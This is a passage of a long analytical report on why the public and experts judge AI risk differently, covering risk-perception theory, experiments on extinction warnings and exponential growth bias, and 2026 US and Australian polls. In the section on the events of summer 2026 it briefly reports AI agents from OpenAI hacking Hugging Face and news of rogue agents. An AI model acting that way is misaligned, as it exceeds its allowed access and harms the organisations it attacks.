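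The spread of AI has not reassured people much. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, similar to those in its 2022 report, even though chatbots had become commonplace in between. The review *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the factors that influence how risky people think AI is, but notes a lack of systematic research on how people form these perceptions. Familiarity may make people less afraid of AI, but people who are already afraid may also avoid becoming familiar with it.

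A more basic problem with applying the account to AI is that it doesn't specify which experts the public would end up agreeing with. A lay person who learned everything Yampolskiy knows might put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and one who learned everything LeCun knows might put it below 1%. Some misunderstandings would even make lay people less worried than experts. For instance, people who underestimate exponential growth will probably be slower to worry about rapid progress in AI.

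### Risks that other people impose

People often demand more protection from a risk they didn't choose, especially if they distrust whoever imposes it. This can be reasonable. Suppose a hobby and a nearby factory each give someone a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. The person enjoys the hobby, and can take precautions or give it up. The factory's owner takes the profits, and the neighbours can do little about the danger except move away. It makes sense to want the factory to be safer than the hobby, even if both figures are correct.

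The factory's figure may also be wrong. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner is hiding a danger 100 times as large. In units of 1 in 100,000, the neighbour's estimate of the risk is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9.

Distrust has made the estimate of the risk almost 11 times as large, even for someone who cares only about expected deaths. An expert who trusts the owner would call this an overreaction, although they agree about how factories work and disagree only about the owner.

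The theory predicts that people will worry most about AI that others use on them. The German public's highest risk ratings in Brauner and colleagues' study fit this well, because they mostly concerned such uses, including surveillance and hiring, where the people affected don't choose the software. The low rating Italian workers gave generative AI also fits, since they could mostly decide for themselves whether to use ChatGPT. But neither study measured whether people felt the AI was imposed on them, so we are fitting the theory to existing results.

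Lack of choice may also matter separately from dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) re-examined the psychometric traits and found that catastrophe, fatality and dread still grouped together, but for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. A model with only two factors, dread and unknown risk, could therefore miss people's objection to having no say.

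There is direct evidence that many Americans distrust the people who develop AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that a national panel viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. The difference came mainly from a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, so people were accusing AI scientists of carelessness more than of bias or dishonesty. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that these views did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life.

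It's less clear that distrust of scientists explains worry about AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but AI was not a polarised issue. If trust in scientists strongly affected views of AI, the parties should have differed about AI too. People who worry about AI may be thinking of companies, which polls from 2026 asked about directly.

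Another possibility is that people doubt the science itself. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argues that trust in organisations and experts only marginally influences perceived risk compared with trust in what science knows. With AI, someone can believe that a company sincerely wants its models to be safe and still doubt that anyone understands the models well enough to make them so. More honesty from the company would not reassure this person, who might worry more after hearing what its engineers don't understand.

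### What experts stand to gain

Experts may also be more favourable to AI because they expect more benefit from it. The League members in the 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. If AI experts reason the same way, they could agree with the public about every risk and still judge AI more favourably overall.

The paired surveys fit this explanation better than any of the others. The experts Pew surveyed were far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the two groups' overall judgements differed mainly because they saw different benefits.

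But we can't tell how much of this comes from self-interest, because people who already think well of AI are more likely to go into the field. To separate the two, we would need to survey the same people before and after they enter the field.

If self-interest alone explained experts' judgments, they would also generally play down the harms of their own technology, but they don't. German experts saw more risk than the public in AI that favours certain groups, a bias that is often the developers' fault. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned about the work they are paid to do. A slowdown imposed on every company might reduce the value of their shares, even if it didn't hurt their employer's position against competitors.

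According to the *cultural theory of risk*, developed by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, people judge dangers through their general view of how society should work. Someone who finds one technology threatening will therefore tend to find others threatening too. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for this pattern in a Pew survey of 5,255 US adults. They divided respondents into four groups by their answers about AI, and the most worried group made up 29%. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving problems such as speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel.

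Speeding drivers have nothing to do with AGI, so part of the fear of AI that surveys record seems to be a broader tendency to see danger. Rafe and colleagues interpret this tendency as a worldview. It could also be a habit of giving strong answers, since people who tick "major problem" for one item may tick it for the next without much thought. The exception was the question of whether AI drove better or worse than humans, where people's answers depended on trust, not on their level of concern.

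If AI experts are less inclined to see danger in general, they should also worry less than the public about pesticides and drunk drivers. Brauner and colleagues asked only about AI, so their results can't show whether this is so. Adding a few unrelated hazards to each paired survey would help to separate a difference over AI from a difference in temperament.

### Doubts about a distinct expert way of judging risk

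Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently, as we have assumed so far, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones did not separate the effect of expertise from social and demographic differences between the groups. For example, if most of the experts are men, and men tend to rate risks lower than women do, a study will find a gap between experts and the public even if expertise has no effect.

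AI surveys are open to the same criticism, since men make up a far larger share of their expert samples than of the public. But the gap in Pew's survey was much too large for gender alone to explain. Age or education may explain more of it, but demographics probably don't explain all of it.

The evidence on accuracy was even thinner. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, found only one earlier study that had tested whether experts judged the size of risks better than lay people. Its 15 experts, from a mixture of fields, estimated annual deaths more accurately than lay people did. For a hazard such as nuclear power, this kind of test can also be circular. No one could count the victims of a major accident that hadn't happened, so the estimates of how dangerous reactors were came from experts, and an expert who agreed with those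 estimates was agreeing with other experts.

Sjöberg writes that experts generally see as much risk as the public does, and that their judgements have the same structure. But when experts are responsible for managing a risk, they consider it drastically smaller than the public does. The radiation experts who worried about radon but not about nuclear waste are an example. The reason could be self-interest, or that people who manage a risk know which precautions are in place.

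Applied to AI, this theory predicts that the engineers who build and safeguard a model will be less worried about it than other AI experts, and that those other experts will think much as the public does. The first prediction is hard to test with existing data. Field's industry respondents were slightly less worried than the academics, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion. The second prediction seems wrong, or at least too strong. Brauner's experts were academics, and they were much less worried about self-driving cars and planes than the public was, even though most of them presumably had no responsibility for those systems.

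### A hazard without an accident record

Experts in the original studies could base their judgements of most hazards, such as motorcycles and surgery, on records of how many people had died. No such record exists for a catastrophe caused by AI, which also weakens the comparison.

*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, a review of research on expert forecasts by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, concludes that experts often give poor probabilities when they lack relevant background data or don't find out whether their earlier judgements were right. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% can never check that estimate against what happened, as weather forecasters can the next day. Expertise may help such a researcher understand how a disaster could happen but not make the estimate reliable.

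An AI expert can still multiply a probability by a death toll, but the probability is a personal judgement. Yampolskiy's estimate would give a result at least 99 times as large as LeCun's. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate doubled when the question described a more specific route to extinction, whereas the number of motorcycle deaths doesn't depend on how a question is worded. So there is little reason to expect experts to judge catastrophic AI as the Oregon psychologists described, with scores that closely follow a technical estimate.

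This argument does not apply equally to all AI. Self-driving cars have crashed on real roads, and investigators can compare their accident rates with those of human drivers. Banks can add up what they lose to AI-assisted fraud. On these subjects, an expert may well know something that would change a lay person's mind. The case for deferring to experts is therefore strongest for AI systems already in wide use and weakest for AGI, even though people ask experts for a numerical estimate most often about AGI.

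## Experiments on warnings and on noticing gradual change

Experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds about AI, whereas surveys only record what they already believe. If lay people think only a separate kind of machine is seriously dangerous, warnings about that machine might make ordinary AI seem harmless by comparison, and a series of small improvements in ordinary AI might not worry them. Researchers have tested something close to the first possibility. The evidence on the second comes from studies involving pollution figures, epidemics and frozen lakes rather than AI.

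### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

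One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

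The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings. A dash means that the experiment did not include that measure.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
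| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 results remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance.

The existential headlines therefore made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made present harms seem less serious. The only result that supports the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The same rating rose slightly in the third experiment, which was larger and in which each participant rated all the statements about each type of outcome instead of one chosen at random.

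The clearest effects are on the most ambiguous measure, the "capability" question. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean that someone now expects a catastrophe or only that they now think one is possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

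Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened, which is odd if taken literally. The scale stopped at 10, which may have left too little room above job losses, or some participants may not have taken the catastrophic statements seriously. The title of the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, fits the likelihood ratings but not the impact ratings.

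Ratings of existential and immediate risks also formed two separate factors, so participants did not treat extinction as the far end of a single scale of AI harm. This gives a little support to drawing the line by kind. However, participants were rating kinds of harm rather than kinds of machine, and someone could think the same system might cause both harms.

A rating scale is also a lenient test of whether extinction warnings distract people from other risks, because respondents can rate every risk highly. Critics of the warnings are largely worried about competition for limited newspaper space, research money and politicians' time. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks it covers, even if voters are concerned about all of them.

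### Which messages people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI to find out which would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each round.

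Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. That aim explains what they measured, though it doesn't make their results wrong. A respondent who is certain that AI will kill everyone could still choose the message about jobs if they thought a petition might save some jobs but would do nothing about extinction. The test therefore provides very little evidence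 about which dangers people believe in.

The method also has to rank one theme last, even if every message is persuasive. Since nobody saw a control message, we can't tell whether the existential messages had any effect. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a single line about AI having been "a good therapist" until the speaker began to doubt what was real. An unusually clumsy message about extinction could have lowered its theme's average in the same way, and a better one might have raised it.

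The test is also in some tension with the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. People in those groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People can pick a message in a forced choice and still not take political action, such as going to a town hall.

The paper suggests that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people for psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper doesn't test any of these explanations. The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to contradict the first explanation, because it showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack and did affect public opinion. The researchers reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of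 them remembered cities burning in the Second World War. On this view, people can face the thought of mass death if they can picture how it would happen. That would also explain why weapons of mass destruction was a more effective theme than existential risk, although the researchers suspect that news about global security helped.

If they are right, the important distinction for the public is between dangers people can picture and dangers they can't, rather than between AGI and ordinary AI. People can easily imagine a familiar chatbot harming a child. Films have made a robot army easy to imagine too, but Trippenbach and colleagues think such films encourage people to treat the whole subject as fiction.

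### Longer arguments, put to experts and newcomers

Headlines and one-line messages are weak treatments. Field gave AI experts something more substantial, a passage that took up to five minutes to read, and had them rate the survey's nine statements both before and after. Field assigned one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
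- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction

Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but none of the passages produced a statistically significant change. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews, centred on AI as either a tool or an agent, and that a short text won't change them.

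That may be so, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the change in people's ratings typically varied by about one point on the five-point scale, the difference between two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. The largest effect Hoes and Gilardi found on a five-point scale was 0.28 points. Field could easily have missed an effect that size, so we can't conclude that experts are harder to persuade than the public.

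The audience of about 180 people at Harvard in March 2026 heard a much longer argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after.

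The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which was a move of only one range on the seven-range scale respondents had to use. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

The less people had known about the subject, the more they moved:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
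|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments. Two of the ten became less worried, perhaps because of something in Kestin's questions, but two people are too few to show a trend. More interestingly, the groups had started with similar estimates. Beforehand, knowing the arguments well was not associated with a higher estimate of the risk, at least among people who chose to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

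The study had no control group, so we don't know how the answers would have changed without the talk. Random changes would go in both directions about equally often, and a split of 29 to 6 is too lopsided for that. Something at the event must have changed people's answers, and it could have been the arguments or the social pressure of sitting in a room with a confident speaker and a sympathetic crowd. Soares was also one of the survey's two authors. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so we don't know whether the newcomers' 12-point increase was still there a month later. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk had not impressed them, the results overstate its effect.

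The Harvard and Zurich results make it hard to argue that people refuse to listen to warnings about extinction. People who read five headlines took the risk a little more seriously, and newcomers who listened for an hour seem to have changed their views more. Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right that such people won't sign petitions. But all these warnings described catastrophic outcomes, and none required anyone to notice that a system had become slightly more capable than the last one.

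### Why people underestimate exponential growth

One of Field's experts complained that the assigned passage extrapolated "naively from a graph". By that logic, the expert wrote, transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length that is meaningful in physics. This is a fair warning about trends that can't continue, but when growth really is exponential, most people make the opposite mistake and greatly underestimate it. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*.

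Suppose some quantity doubles every seven months. Someone who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line will fall further and further behind:

| Months | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Straight line from the first step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

After seven months the two forecasts agree exactly. After 28 months the quantity has grown 16-fold, and the straight line gives only 5-fold.

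The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria measured the bias in 1975. Timmers and Wagenaar describe the method and the main result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. Participants saw a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one number for each year from 1971 to 1975, and predicted a later value by intuition. The correct prediction for 1980 is 22,026, because the number grows each year by a factor of about 2.72, the constant *e*.

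In general, if the true yearly factor is *e*^*b*, people answered as though it were

α × *e*^(β*b*),

where α reflects a person's willingness to name large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account. Someone who extrapolated perfectly would have a value of 1 for both. For most participants β was only about 0.2, with α at 1 or a little above. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and predicts about 400 for 1980. Even a straight line drawn through the last two numbers would reach 613. Graphs made matters worse. There β was about 0.04, which gives a prediction of about 180.

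Giving people more data points did not improve their predictions of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth from 3 to 148 using three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw only 3, 20 and 148 made predictions about three times as high as those who saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The researchers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers are added in between. But the students who saw fewer numbers were no better at detecting the growth rate. They were only more willing to name a large number, and might have guessed too high if the series had grown more slowly.

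This result could matter for AI because developers release new versions every few months. A reader who follows every release sees smaller, more frequent steps than one who checks once a year. If people respond to AI results as the students responded to these numbers, the reader who follows every release would expect less progress.

Presenting growth as decline can also reduce the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the growth, so that students saw a shrinking quantity and had to predict how far it would fall. In their illustration, an index drops from 22,026 to 403 in four years and to 3 after another five. About a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly, and β for the typical student rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. Population growth, for instance, can be shown as the shrinking area of land per person. The equivalent for AI might be the falling cost of completing a given task with a model.

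Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tried a different remedy in March 2020, during the first wave of the coronavirus pandemic. They told 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, that a country had 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days. Half learned that infections were growing by 26% a day, and the others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. The right answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among those given the daily percentage and 256,000 among those given the doubling time.

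At least 83% of the students in each group thought that other participants had guessed too low, yet most had guessed too low themselves. They also badly underestimated how many infections a country could avoid by slowing the spread, even more than their other answers would imply. If the same holds for AI, people who underestimate how fast it will improve may also underestimate how much difference a slowdown would make.

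The bias seems to affect what people want done as well as what they expect. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans thought the virus was spreading roughly linearly, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for distancing. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which reports a replication with students, the correction consisted of extra arithmetical steps that let people work out the final number gradually.

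### Whether the bias applies to AI

Trippenbach and colleagues assume that exponential growth bias makes people dismiss forecasts of very rapid AI progress as unrealistic. This is plausible and fits Todd's scoring of past forecasts, in which the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. But forecasters can underestimate progress for many other reasons, and the experts underestimated it too.

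Epidemics also differ from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Infections are easy to count, and each one does roughly the same kind of harm. Scores on AI tests usually have a maximum, so a model that scores 60% can't double its score. Some other measures of AI have no maximum, but a model that doubles on one of them is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Epidemics grow exponentially for a well-understood reason, which is that each patient infects others. Experts still disagree about whether AI progress has a similar mechanism and how long it would last.

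The bias can't explain the main disagreement between the public and experts, either. If experts are better at judging growth, the bias should make lay people calmer than experts, but in most paired surveys lay people are more worried. It might still explain why someone who already worries about jobs or deepfakes thinks nothing of hearing that a new model is slightly better at virology. They would only have to assume that the next few steps will be as small as the last one, even if they don't believe in a special category of "real AGI".

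### Frozen lakes and sudden changes

Climate researchers face a similar problem, because a town's winters can warm for decades without any one winter seeming remarkable. As a student at Princeton, Grace Liu noticed that older residents talked about the warming by recalling how they used to skate on the local lake, which had stopped freezing.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran a series of experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, while others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both sets of data so that the trends were equally strong. People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town 0.4 standard deviations higher. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had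 seen the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The result also held with real data.

In follow-up experiments, 398 people said whether they saw a sudden shift and, if so, when. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, reports that people were more likely to see one in the lake record and agreed more closely about the year. But the underlying change was gradual, and the researchers call the shift an "illusion".

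The lake example may have had other advantages. People may find it easier to care about skating than about a fraction of a degree, and a yes-or-no record is easier to read. Liu and colleagues accept that both could have contributed.

These experiments suggest a rival explanation for why some people draw lines by kind. They may think AI danger begins at a definite point because they have heard about AI mostly in yes-or-no terms, such as whether it has passed a famous exam or whether AGI has "arrived", and not because they have a theory about autonomy or general intelligence. Hearing about AI this way could be enough to make gradual progress look like a jump. If so, the same people might draw a line by degree after seeing the results plotted as a curve.

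This remains an inference for AI, because no experiment seems to have shown people the results of successive AI models and measured how their concern changed. Such an experiment would be quite easy to run. Researchers could present the same two years of improvement to everyone, but show some people every release, others one model a year, and others a list of tasks that each model could or couldn't do.

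Participants in the climate experiments saw decades of data in a minute, whereas the people they are meant to represent lived through the change and got used to it. People who encounter each new AI model as it comes out may likewise reset their idea of normal every time, which a chart in a survey can't reproduce.

### Reporting a small capability gain

A developer or government agency that has to report a small gain can apply some of these findings, with caution. Comparing a new model only with the previous one will make the change look small, so it would be better to include models from one and two years earlier as well. Three or four well-spaced results may also give a stronger impression of growth than a dozen close together, although the students in the 1978 experiment were not judging the growth rate any better.

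When a measure has grown exponentially for a long time, a doubling time is probably easier to understand than a percentage, but calculating a doubling time takes more than two results. Anthropic's graders estimated that reproducing one exercise without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. After five more versions, the figure would reach 48 days if it rose by the same number of days each time, or about 270 if it rose by the same proportion. Both forecasts fit the two results perfectly, so a company that published only the second would deserve the complaint that Field's expert made about graphs.

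A yes-or-no statement is the most tempting option because it is concrete and easy to remember, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Liu's co-author Rachit Dubey told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people", arguing that the lake record showed the same warming as the temperature graph. That is true, and researchers don't choose the temperature at which water freezes, but people usually do choose the thresholds in AI testing. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virology task where Anthropic treats 0.80 as notable. A headline saying that AI had "crossed the virology line" would have been accurate about that score but misleading about the model, which biologists rated no higher than its predecessor.

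The opposite message can mislead just as badly. A lake that is slowly warming freezes in some winters and not in others, so even a yes-or-no record reveals the trend as the frozen years become rarer. A capability that improves steadily towards a fixed threshold instead produces a series of "no" verdicts followed by a "yes". Each "no" sounds like the one before it, even if the model has covered half the remaining distance. People who heard only these verdicts would have good reason to think, when the "yes" came, that a dangerous new kind of system had suddenly appeared.

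One way around this is to repeat the test and publish how often the model succeeds. Suppose last year's model gave a novice usable help with a hazardous task in 3 of 20 attempts, and this year's does so in 8 of 20. Each attempt is as easy to picture as a frozen lake, and readers can see the danger growing before it reaches anyone's threshold. They can also see that 12 attempts still failed. A company would be wise to point out those failures before its critics do.

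## Opinion polls before and after the AI warnings of 2026

Experiments can measure what people think a few minutes after they read a headline or hear a talk. The AI warnings of 2026 reached far more people over several weeks, and pollsters asked about AI before and after them. Two writers had already made quite different predictions about how the public might respond to this kind of news.

### Two predictions

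Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017. It draws on a psychology experiment in which smoke enters a room where students are sitting. A student who is alone acts 75% of the time, but students in a group are much less likely to act. Each of them sees that the others look calm, and nobody wants to be the one who panics over nothing.

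Yudkowsky thinks these students are more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, yet people leave when they hear one because everyone then knows that leaving is acceptable. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, so people would have to act while it still seemed embarrassing to be alarmed. In an extract in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he warned that the alternative was to wait until it was too late to help much, or until it was "essentially over".

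In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, Herd is more hopeful that people will change their minds. Herd compares AI to COVID, which most people ignored until a few became very worried and forcefully told their friends. Average attitudes then changed within weeks. Herd thinks the same could happen with AI once people see systems that are intelligent, pursue goals and persist over time. In Herd's view, the best trigger would be agents that are too incompetent to take over the world but can cause expensive damage, or that attempt some mischief and fail.

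Yudkowsky's prediction is mainly about what people feel able to say and do in front of others, and Herd's is about what they believe and how urgent the issue seems to them, so the two are not exact opposites. People across a country could become terrified of AI and still each think it would be embarrassing to mention it.

### The events of summer and September

Something like Herd's trigger happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Washington was still rattled by the hack at the time, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Coxon's warning got 142 million views on X. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed at the company, agreed that AI could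 kill humanity.

Politicians responded within about a day. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing to build "a death machine", and the Republican Ted Cruz, who strongly advocates beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI. President Trump dismissed the warnings about human extinction.

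### Four polls from the autumn

Public First conducted the first of the autumn polls for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, surveying 2,064 US adults online with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. The three groups add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But someone who sees a moderate risk may not be afraid, and without this group the total is 37%. "Moderate" could also mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

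CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

Concern about survival was higher still in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 73% in total, but the wording is mild enough that people who think the threat very unlikely could still say they were somewhat concerned.

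Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity," while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents, when fear of autonomous machines should have been unusually high.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published their poll on 8 October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who responded to the poll, worried most about losing work to self-driving trucks but also mentioned *The Terminator*.

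Three of the four polls asked about slowing or stopping development, and the results depended heavily on the options offered. When Public First offered two main positions, 48% said AI was "good enough" and its development should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing than for stopping. Many of the people who told Public First they wanted a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

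### Comparisons that create a false surge

These polls show that many Americans were worried about AI after the warnings, but not that the warnings caused the worry. In a survey from February and March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found 41% concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The 32-point gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73% about seven months later is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about something that *will* end humanity and didn't mention AI, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten humanity.

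Even polls by the same company can be hard to compare. In Public First's March 2023 poll, about half of Americans with an opinion put the chance of extinction from AI within a hundred years below 1%. In the company's September 2026 poll, 37% of respondents called the risk at least significant. Opinion may well have changed a great deal between the two polls, but people gave percentages in the first and chose between words in the second, and only the first set a time limit.

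A majority had also given an alarming answer before September. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. People were also worried about the pace of AI before the warnings. In January 2026, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in February 63% of adults told Pew it was advancing too quickly. The 64% in October is only slightly higher than either figure, although the three polls used different questions and samples.

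### What repeated questions show

A pollster can measure change only by asking similar samples the same question at different times. The longest series cited here is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which covers whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) have repeated questions about jobs. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives two years of answers on whether AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question on whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades".

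Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", with results that run until about the time of the September warnings. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers by political outlook.

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, US) | 38% in 2022 | 52% in 2023 and in June 2026 |
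| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup, US) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, US) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Risks of AI outweigh benefits (Lowy Institute, Australia) | 52% in 2024 | 64% in 2026 |
| AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades (Roy Morgan, Australia) | 20% in 2023 | 25% in October 2025 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov, US) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
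| The same, conservatives (YouGov, US) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |

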